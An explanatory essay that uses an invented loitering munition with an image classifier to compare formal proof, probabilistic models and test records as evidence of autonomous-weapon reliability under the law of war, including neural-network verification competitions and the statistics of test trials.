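# Proof, Probability and Testing as Evidence of Weapon Reliability

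## What it means to call a weapon reliable, and what counts as evidence

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). The category is older than artificial intelligence and includes mines and ship-defence guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which has been in service since 1980 and uses radar to find incoming missiles and shoot them down. Armed forces have so far used most of these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. Machine learning is now widening the range of targets and places, which increases the number of things a weapon can hit by mistake.

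Before a state fields such a weapon, someone has to vouch for it, usually in terms of its reliability, which is the probability that it does what its users intend under stated conditions. As evidence, engineers can offer a mathematical proof about its software, a failure probability calculated from a model, an estimate from many simulated runs, or a record of tests. The definition leaves open which tasks and conditions a reliability figure should cover. A weapon has to do several things in a row, each with its own failure rate, and a figure for one set of conditions may be of little use to a commander in another. The ICRC adds that these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to hack, spoof or deceive them.

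### An invented munition

The example throughout is an invented loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and chooses the target type "armoured vehicle", which covers tanks and armoured personnel carriers. A camera photographs the ground, and the software passes every vehicle it finds to a learned image classifier. Engineers built the classifier by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until it sorted a collection of labelled pictures correctly, rather than by writing rules about what a tank looks like. The classifier gives each vehicle a score, and if the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the munition dives without a person looking at the picture first. Raising the threshold makes the munition strike fewer civilian vehicles but miss more tanks, so its makers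 can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

The nearest real counterpart is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. The lawyer Aurel Sari summarises the manufacturer's account in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Harpy flies to a set area, compares any radar signal it picks up with a stored database of hostile systems, and dives onto the source when it finds a match. If the radar goes silent, the munition breaks off the attack. Few civilian objects emit a signal like that of an air-defence radar, but many look roughly like a tank from above, especially at dusk or under a tarpaulin.

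Even so, the example is fairly favourable. The ICRC counts tanks and armoured personnel carriers among objects that are military by nature, which makes them easier to tell apart from civilian objects. It contrasts them with utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, since a similar truck full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a strike.

### Three ways to fail

The munition can fail to function, because the engine stops or the warhead does not explode. It can miss, as when the classifier picks out a real tank but the munition lands forty metres away. It can also misidentify, attacking a person or object that is not the kind of target its operator set it to attack. A munition that mistakes a bus for a tank may still fly, hit and detonate as designed. A manufacturer who reports 98% reliability could be counting only launches, flights and detonations, and that figure would not measure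 how often the munition misidentifies targets.

Human crews can also hit a misidentified target accurately. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes two US air attacks on ICRC warehouses during Operation Enduring Freedom, the campaign that began in Afghanistan in 2001. The missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. The mistake was in the choice of target, a task the invented munition leaves to a classifier.

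All three failures matter legally. Munitions that fail to explode can kill civilians long afterwards, and a weapon that lands too far from its aimpoint may be unlawful for that reason alone. Misidentification matters most. The law of war requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is one. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object, not just its category. Even though mobile rocket launchers are generally lawful targets, the attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. A soldier with a rifle makes that judgement personally. Boulanin (2015) points out in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that with automated target recognition, whether the user acts lawfully depends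 mainly on how well the system works.

Missing a target and misidentifying one can also cause harm in different places. A munition that misses a tank lands near it, and a commander can find out in advance who is nearby. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a target could hit it anywhere in the search area.

Misidentifying a target is not the same as breaking the law, though. The duty to verify requires attackers to do everything feasible to identify a target correctly, so an attacker who did that and still hit a bus has not necessarily broken the rule. Sari recounts that states negotiating it in the 1970s rejected draft wording that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" correct identification, because they thought it unrealistic. An enemy army's ammunition lorry is a lawful target even if the munition misidentified it. If the munition strikes an armoured ambulance, the classifier may have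 labelled the vehicle correctly, but the law still protected it. A misidentification rate is therefore an indirect measure of whether strikes are lawful, and a fairly good one for tanks.

### Legal review and the ban on indiscriminate weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to examine any new weapon that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This legal review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, and reviewers need not foresee every misuse. The ICRC's 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* lists what they should consider, including "the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism" and its failure rates. It recommends that they have the power to order tests,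 and it warns purchasing states against relying on the vendor's view alone. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it with a checklist that limits it to the good conditions. More than 170 states are party to the treaty, but by a 2019 count fewer than 20 were known to carry out reviews. The United States, which is not a party, does so as a matter of policy. Boulanin notes that no international body oversees the reviews and no established standards govern them, so each state decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

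Reviewers apply the ban on indiscriminate weapons, among other rules. Additional Protocol I prohibits means of combat that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Customary law contains the same two prohibitions and binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. The first prohibition is more pressing for a munition with a classifier, and the ICRC distinguishes reliability in selecting a target from accuracy in striking it. In the ICRC's reading, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. The conditions a reviewer attaches therefore matter, because they help determine which circumstances count as normal. Another rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks with otherwise lawful weapons. The ICRC gives the example of an operator who activates an autonomous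 weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. So the invented munition might be lawful to use over an empty desert but unlawful to use over a motorway, even with identical software. Neither rule states a tolerable failure rate, although some treaties on particular munitions set figures for narrower kinds of failure.

### Four kinds of evidence

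A reviewer who asks whether the munition is reliable enough might receive any of the four kinds of evidence below. Two of them depend on a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour that a proof or a test checks, such as "the munition never dives at a point outside the box on the map."

| Kind of evidence | What engineers examine | What they conclude | What they assume | How it can be wrong |
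|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof (formal verification) | A mathematical model of the system, set against a specification | The model meets the specification for every input in a stated set | The model matches the real software and hardware, and the specification captures what matters | The specification omits something; an input falls outside the set; a sensor behaves differently from the model |
| Calculated probability (probabilistic model checking) | A model made of steps with known probabilities | The exact probability of an event in that model | The step probabilities are right and the model omits no important step | One input figure is off; two failures that look independent share a cause |
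| Statistical estimate (statistical model checking) | Many random runs of a model or of the system | An estimate of the probability, with a margin of error | The runs represent real situations in the right proportions | Simulated scenes are too clean; the failure is so rare that no run produces it |
| Test record | Results of trials with the real weapon | How often it failed, and from that a confidence bound, a limit on how high its failure probability is likely to be | The trials resemble use, and the weapon has not changed since | Too few trials; easy conditions; successes that nobody can explain |

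Different kinds of evidence suit different parts of the munition. The rule that the munition must stay inside a box on the map is mostly arithmetic on coordinates, and a proof can cover every position the navigation system might report. The proof cannot show that the reported position is correct, so an engineer might estimate the probability of an undetected error. Suppose the satellite positioning drifts badly on one flight in 1,000, and a cross-check against a terrain map misses the drift one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the munition leaves its box unnoticed on one flight in 100,000. If a single software fault can cause both, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000, and the engineer could not tell this from the calculation.

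It is harder to prove that the classifier is correct, because nobody knows how to write down, in terms of pixels, what makes a picture a picture of a tank, so there is no obvious specification to prove. A calculation can include the classifier as one of its steps, but in practice the probability for that step comes from running the classifier on pictures or flying it over vehicles. The evidence about misidentification therefore comes largely from the statistical estimate and the test record. Buchan doubts how much a good record can show about a weapon whose own developers cannot explain how it works. Without a sound technical account of why the system tells combatants from civilians, its success in tests may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too strong if the tests were numerous and realistic, since luck rarely lasts through a long run of fair trials, but it is fair to worry about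 whether the success will continue elsewhere.

### One in a million of what?

Suppose the maker of the munition promises no more than one misidentification per million engagements. That promise is about strikes, but engineers can most directly measure the classifier's false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly labels as armoured. Converting one figure to the other requires a fact about the place where the munition is used.

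Let *N* be the number of civilian vehicles in the search area for each valid target, *f* the false-alarm rate per civilian vehicle, and *d* the share of valid targets that the munitions engage. For each valid target there are then, on average, *d* correct engagements and *N* × *f* wrong ones, so

share of engagements that are wrong = *Nf* / (*Nf* + *d*).

If there are 1,000 civilian vehicles for each valid target, the munitions engage every valid target, and the classifier's false-alarm rate is only 1 in 10,000, then *Nf* is 0.1 and the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the munitions engaged only half of the valid targets, that share would be about 17%. Getting down to one wrong engagement per million, with every valid target engaged, would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

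| Civilian vehicles per valid target | Wrong engagements at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 | False-alarm rate needed for one wrong engagement per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | about 9% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100,000 | about 91% | 1 in 100 billion |

Because *N* and *f* enter only as a product, reducing the traffic the munition encounters by a given factor does as much good as improving the classifier by the same factor. This gives some numerical support to the ICRC's recommendation that states confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. If the enemy's tanks have driven off before the munition arrives, no valid targets remain, and every engagement is wrong however good the classifier is.

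Other denominators can make the same weapon look far better. Say the camera takes 100 pictures of each vehicle, one false reading is enough to trigger a dive, and errors in different pictures are independent. An error rate of one in a million per picture then produces roughly 1 in 10,000 per vehicle, and with 1,000 civilian vehicles per valid target that is the 9% again. The maker could truthfully advertise one error in a million. (Successive pictures of the same vehicle are in fact far from independent, so a real maker would have to measure the rate per vehicle and could not multiply it up like this.)

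The figure is different again when counted per flight. A munition that passes 1,000 civilian vehicles and no tanks has roughly a 10% chance of striking one of those vehicles.

The engagement is probably the unit that best matches the law, since the ICRC treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack. But the commander decides only once, at launch, and has to answer for everything the munition might strike over the whole area and period. The risk per flight is at least as useful for that decision, and it also depends on the traffic.

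The false-alarm rate is an average over a particular mix of vehicles. Suppose that one civilian vehicle in 100 is a tracked excavator, and that the classifier labels one excavator in 100 as a tank and makes no other errors. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, as before. If the munition is then used over a district where road crews are at work and one civilian vehicle in ten is an excavator, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 civilian vehicles for each valid target, half of all engagements are wrong. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the tests and those in use.

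## The case for proof

Testing a munition shows how it behaved on the occasions tried. A proof can also cover untried occasions, as long as they fall within the set that the proof states. James Edmondson and Sagar Chaki argue that autonomous systems need such proof before anyone lets them make life-critical decisions. They make this argument in an appendix to a report by Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense. They write that traditional testing examines only some scenarios, whereas formal methods work through a program's logic in every state it can reach. They expect autonomous systems to outgrow both current and future testing methods.

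The simplest argument for proof is that there are too many possible inputs to test. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms, so no test programme will cover a noticeable share of them. On its own this argument is fairly weak, because nearly all of those images look like static and a tester needs only a representative sample of the ones a camera will take.

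Testing on a fair sample does not protect against an enemy who searches for errors. Suppose a classifier labels one in a billion realistic pictures of buses as a tank. A million random test pictures would have about one chance in 1,000 of including one of these. But an enemy who captures a munition can copy its classifier and have a computer adjust a picture of a bus, a little at a time, in whichever direction most raises its score for "tank". On ordinary classifiers this search often succeeds quickly. The enemy could try to paint the resulting pattern on real buses, or run the search the other way to hide tanks. In another IDA paper, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) consider rare but catastrophic failures harder to avoid in defence than in commerce. If engineers prove that the classifier mislabels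 no picture in a stated set, the enemy cannot find an error in that set, however long the search.

Some rare failures can happen without any enemy action. Suppose the munition's software checks that a vehicle is inside the operator's box, then takes a fifth of a second to order the dive. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second covers four metres in that time. If the box is ten kilometres square and vehicles drive through it in random directions, the munition will dive at a vehicle that has just left the box about once in 2,000 dives. A campaign of 200 test dives has a 90% chance of missing the fault. A model checker, a program that searches every state a model of the system can reach, would find it and return the sequence of events that leads to the bad dive.

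Model checking is a mature technique for conventional software. Three of its inventors won the 2007 Turing Award, and Microsoft uses it to check Windows device drivers. Haugh and colleagues give an example of a weapon property that engineers could prove this way: a gun cannot fire while its turret is still rotating.

Edmondson and Chaki add that a proof is objective evidence, which several certification bodies can examine independently. That would help a state buying the munition, because its own engineers could recheck the proof instead of taking the vendor's word. Edmondson and Chaki also concede that formal verification takes a lot of time and is in many cases intractable even for small autonomous systems.

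### Britain's requirement

For some years the British Ministry of Defence required contractors who wrote safety-critical software to specify it in mathematical notation and prove that the code met the specification. The requirement was set out in Interim Defence Standard 00-55, published in 1991. The best evidence about how this worked comes from SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether the wind and the ship's motion allow a helicopter to land or take off. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond, Chapman and Pryor, 2000) reports how many faults each stage of the project found and what share of the total effort each stage took.

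The engineers wrote roughly 150 proofs about the specification before most of the code existed. The proofs found about 16% of all the faults for 2.5% of the effort. Unit testing also found about 16% but took 25% of the effort, so the proofs were about ten times as efficient. The engineers also proved some 9,000 small statements about the finished code, which found about 5% of the faults for a similar share of the effort. System testing found more than 20% of the faults for about 10% of the effort.

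This is good evidence that proving properties of a specification early is worth the money. It is weaker evidence that proof beats testing, because the early proofs were done while the easy faults were still there to find, and the system tests still found more. The evidence also comes from a single project, by a firm that specialised in these methods. In 2004 the Ministry moved to a standard that lets contractors choose their evidence as long as they can argue that the system is safe.

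A dispute over a microchip had meanwhile shown how much a buyer can read into the word "proved". In the 1980s, engineers at the Ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and promoted its design as formally proved. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a theorem prover to check that the top-level specification agreed with a more detailed description of the design. Her proof did not extend to the logic gates, and the engineers checked that last step by simulation. Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell the chip, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misled it. Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no court has ruled on what a seller may call a proof.

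Cohn herself had pointed out that a proof is about a mathematical description of a chip, not the physical chip. A reviewer who reads that the munition's software is "proved" should therefore ask which description of the software the engineers used and how they got from that description to the hardware.

### How to verify a neural network

The munition's classifier is probably a neural network, and the methods that worked for SHOLIS do not transfer directly to learned software. The network consists of layers of nodes, each of which adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The specification takes the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set."

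A network with two such nodes is enough to show how the verification works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification is that y always stays below 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would leave infinitely many untested. The verifier instead uses interval arithmetic, which passes the whole range of x through the network at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove the specification, since 2 is more than 1.5. It is too loose because the calculation does not account for the two nodes never reaching 1 together.

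One remedy is to split the problem on the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is exactly 0, and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the specification for infinitely many inputs. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the same search would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

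Each ReLU node can be on or off, so splitting a network with 300 of them produces up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on all of them. Its own method allows temporary violations of the ReLU rules while it searches for a counterexample, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits only on the nodes where repair does not work.

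The best current tools avoid most splits by bounding nodes with straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because the x cancels, which proves the specification without splitting. This works because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve how both nodes depend on x. On a larger network the lines alone are usually too loose, so the tool splits a few nodes, recomputes the lines for each case, and repeats until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

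### From 300 nodes to 138 million settings

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, to advise whether to turn, based on five numbers about the two aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and that it never does if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Some of Katz and colleagues' runs took days, and others never finished.

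These problems are now easy. Developers of verification tools compete every year on a common set of them. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds.

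The problem set has also grown far beyond ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks ranging from a controller with 275 settings to an image classifier with 138 million. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did in 2026 on ACAS Xu and on four sets of image classifiers.

| Networks | Internal settings | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
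|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is a poor guide to difficulty here. The vision transformers, which use the same general design as most large AI models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the tool had much more difficulty with them. The comparison is a bit unfair to the transformers, because whoever proposed the transformer problems had removed those that a simple method could solve. The size of the input set matters at least as much as the size of the network. For VGG-16, the problems concerned changes to a given picture, some to a single pixel and others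 to all of its 150,528 colour values.

Image classifiers also lose accuracy when they are trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues list several classifiers trained this way. One sorts small colour pictures into ten classes, including cars and lorries, and labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the verification tool α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct if every colour value shifts by up to two steps on a scale of 255, a change that a person would hardly notice. The same design, trained to withstand shifts of up to eight steps, labelled only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

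If the munition's maker accepted a similar loss of accuracy, the classifier would mislabel many more ordinary vehicles in return for protection against an enemy who tampers with pictures. Unless tampering is common, that could easily kill more civilians than it saves. The figures come from small academic networks, and a maker with more data might do better, but it would still have to show that the benefit of training for larger provable sets outweighs the added errors on untampered pictures.

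The tools are getting easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

### No formula for a bus

A proof is only as good as its specification, which is probably the most serious objection to relying on proof for the munition. Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, who write about self-driving cars, think methods like Reluplex are promising where engineers can state the requirement mathematically, but they do not think this is possible for systems that interpret camera images (Khlaaf and Ryan, *Verification of the learned model*). Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at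 least ten feet away." Engineers can specify the stopping, but seeing the pedestrian depends on how the system recognises objects from sensor signals. The rule "never dive at a civilian bus" has the same problem, because a bus is no easier to define in pixels than a tank, and engineers use classifiers because they lack such definitions.

Supporters of proof can reply that a specification may use examples in place of a definition. Engineers take a photograph that everybody agrees shows a bus, and prove that the classifier never labels it a tank if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Most of the image problems in the competitions work like this. Khlaaf and Ryan answer that the size of the permitted change is arbitrary, and that nobody can list in advance all the pictures a system will meet. The permitted changes are indeed tiny compared with those that occur outdoors. In one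 family of problems from the 2026 competition, the tools verify that a classifier still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. The example movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a munition circling at 40 metres per second covers in a quarter of a microsecond.

Proofs of this kind are still useful because they rule out the easiest form of tampering around the images the engineers checked, and a network that fails them is probably fragile in other ways. They neither give a misidentification rate nor let a reviewer infer one.

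A more ambitious reply is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. The 2026 competition includes networks in which one part generates a road picture from five numbers, the distance to the car ahead and four that vary the surroundings. The rest of the network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool then checks whether the estimate is close to the true distance for all values of the five numbers within stated ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 such problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. An engineer could do the same for buses, with numbers for height, angle, light and dust. The proof would then cover every picture the generator can produce within those ranges, which is far more useful than covering small changes to one photograph. But the generator is also a learned network, and if it cannot produce a picture of a bus under a tarpaulin, the proof does not cover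 that case.

The third reply is to leave the classifier unproved and put proved software around it. Edmondson and Chaki suggest a monitor that watches the running system and switches to a safer action when a limit is near, and they add that engineers must verify the monitor too. Besides the rule about staying inside the box, engineers could prove that the munition never dives after the time limit, that it strikes at most one target, and that an abort signal always stops it until, say, the last second of the dive. These proofs limit where and when a misidentification can occur, but they do not prevent one.

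A specification can be inadequate even when a network's inputs are not images. The ACAS Xu properties cover the advice a network gives at one moment, but the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over a whole encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a check of the complete loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the network advises again from the new position. The check found encounters that end in a collision, even though it assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. The proofs from 2017 were correct, but the properties they established were not enough to prevent collisions. This seems to count in favour of proof as much as against it, since another formal method exposed the gap.

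### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have also found faults in software with a proof of correctness. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Csmith generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, some of them in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

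The CompCert bugs were in places the proof did not cover. Several were in an early stage that prepares the source code. Others arose because the mathematical model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers. Csmith found no errors in the proved middle part of the compiler in about six years of processor time, though it found errors in the same part of every other compiler the researchers tested.

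Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) got a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most came from false assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as how the operating system handles files or messages. None was an error in the proved protocols. The researchers then built a toolkit that tests only those boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

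Both studies support proof more than their titles suggest, because the proved parts held up very well. They also show that testers should look at the boundaries of the proved parts. For the munition, these include the code that loads the classifier's settings into memory and the code that passes it camera pictures. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug-finding tool on YOLO, a widely used object-recognition program, and found unchecked memory operations that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible settings. A proof about the right settings would not help in that case.

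Tools that verify networks also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such failures, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems that its own developers had designed to catch faulty verifiers. There could be more failures than were counted, because the organisers do not usually know the right answer in advance and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

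Rounding is another difficulty. Many of the tools calculate with exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them, so a result very close to the limit can change from one machine to another. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program could check it. That program can be much smaller than the tool that found the proof, and so easier to trust. Until then, a reviewer who receives a proof from one of these tools should at least ask the maker to repeat it with a second tool.

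Finally, a proof applies to only one version of the software. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to the system can invalidate it, and the munition's makers will want to retrain the classifier whenever the enemy fields a new vehicle. Redoing the proof is less work for a network than it was for SHOLIS, whose engineers wrote their proofs largely by hand, because automatic tools can check the new version against the old specification overnight. The retrained network may well fail some checks that its predecessor passed, and the makers would then have to decide whether to field it anyway.

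## The case for testing and measured failure rates

A test flight exercises the whole munition, including the real lens, the code that loads the classifier's settings, and the processor's rounding. Most of the bugs found in proved software were in parts like these, and a tester can catch them without knowing where to look. Testers also don't need to define a bus in pixels, because someone can look at the vehicle the munition selected and say whether it was a tank.

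Armed forces already buy ammunition on this kind of evidence. A factory makes shells in large lots, inspectors fire a random sample from each lot, and the buyer accepts the lot if few enough of the sampled shells fail, without a formal proof that the fuze works.

The method needs some adjustment for a classifier. Shells vary slightly in manufacture, so testers can fire a sample to estimate how the rest of the lot will perform. Every copy of the munition's classifier is identical and gives the same answer to the same picture, so testers have to sample scenes with different vehicles, roads and weather. Firing 300 munitions at one parked tank tests the engine and the warhead 300 times but the classifier roughly once.

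### Certification by testing

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who once flew fighters for the US Navy, makes this case in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society. She begins with a failure of human control in 1994, when American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown. Cummings doubts that a person who has to decide in seconds, under stress and with too much information, is in meaningful control.

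Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" of these weapons instead of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners for a ban want. Commanders would decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to show, through objective and rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks there would be an obligation to use a weapon if it ever met that standard in fast-moving situations.

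She also concedes that engineers do not know how to test such systems, because they cannot predict when a vision algorithm will misidentify something. Her example is a learned classifier that recognises a school bus in a normal pose but not one lying on its side, a position common on battlefields. Computer vision has improved a lot since 2019, so her low opinion of its accuracy is probably out of date, but its errors are still hard to predict. For a weapon like the invented munition, her proposal amounts to a moratorium until testing methods are good enough.

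Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, draw a similar requirement from the ethics of war. They argue that a state may develop weapons that use AI, but that just preparation for war requires rigorous testing and legal review before deployment. They want testing to continue throughout the weapon's life, with parts repeated whenever it moves to a new environment. Where the stakes are high, they favour data from real conditions over simulated data. They also want weapons to be fielded gradually, and quote a comparison with medical residents, who earn permission for riskier work step by step.

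Regan and Davidovic acknowledge that results generalise less well for these weapons than for conventional ones, because the range of situations is immense and failures are harder to predict. They therefore suggest accepting some risk of failure and making sure the weapon fails harmlessly. They also worry that a state which fears its rivals' progress will skip testing.

Lawyers who review weapons need some of the engineer's arithmetic to understand what a report of "300 tests, no failures" shows about a weapon's reliability. In a 2012 article, the engineer Alan Backstrom and the military lawyer Ian Henderson urged lawyers, engineers and operators to work together on Article 36 reviews.

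### How many clean trials

Suppose the munition has an unknown chance *p* of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, 299 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees such a run therefore either was lucky or has a weapon that fails less than 1% of the time.

To get the number of trials for any failure rate *p* and confidence *C*, set the chance of a clean run equal to 1 − *C* and solve for *n*:

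(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Rounding up gives the numbers below.

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, provided none of them failed. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many trials, but each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million.

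The best technical argument for testing is probably that the number of trials needed does not depend on the size of the network. A classifier with 138 million settings needs the same 299 trials without a failure as one with a few hundred, whereas the proof tools have trouble with some networks of under 100,000.

The trials have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the aim is to show that fewer than 1% of the munition's engagements are misidentifications in a place with 1,000 civilian vehicles for each tank. A run of 299 engagements without a misidentification is enough, but only if the test scenes have the same ratio, which means putting about 299,000 civilian vehicles in front of the camera. Testing against 299 tanks on an empty range would provide almost no evidence about misidentification.

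Testing the camera on so many vehicles is fairly easy because engineers don't have to detonate any warheads. They can mount the camera and classifier under an ordinary aircraft, fly it over a motorway, and record every vehicle that would have triggered a dive. A busy motorway carries roughly 100,000 vehicles a day.

Three sunny days over one road do not provide 300,000 independent trials. If the classifier has trouble with wet tarpaulins, no amount of testing on dry days will reveal it. A cautious tester would spread the flights over many places and seasons, and would count the vehicles from one flight as far fewer trials than there are vehicles.

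### When something fails

Real test campaigns usually include some failures. The standard method for these cases is the exact bound that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the highest true failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as the test did, or fewer.

With one failure in 299 trials, the observed rate is 0.33%, but the upper bound is about 1.6%. With two failures, the bound is about 2.1%. To bring the bound back to 1%, a tester needs 473 trials in total after one failure, or 628 after two. With no failures, the method reduces to the clean-run formula.

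Test plans should often allow a few failures, because a test that allows none is likely to reject good weapons. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the buyer permits, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2,800. A maker who understands this will want a longer test that allows some failures, and a buyer has no reason to refuse.

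The maker and the buyer have to agree on the test plan in advance. If a munition has a true failure rate of 1% and its maker runs the 299-trial test ten times, there is a 40% chance that at least one run has no failures. If the maker reports only that run, the certificate is worthless. It is harder to judge a maker who finds a failure, tries to repair the cause and starts counting again from zero. Restarting is fair if the repair worked, but otherwise it only discards an unfavourable result. A buyer could reasonably insist that earlier failures stay in the record until the maker has shown what caused them.

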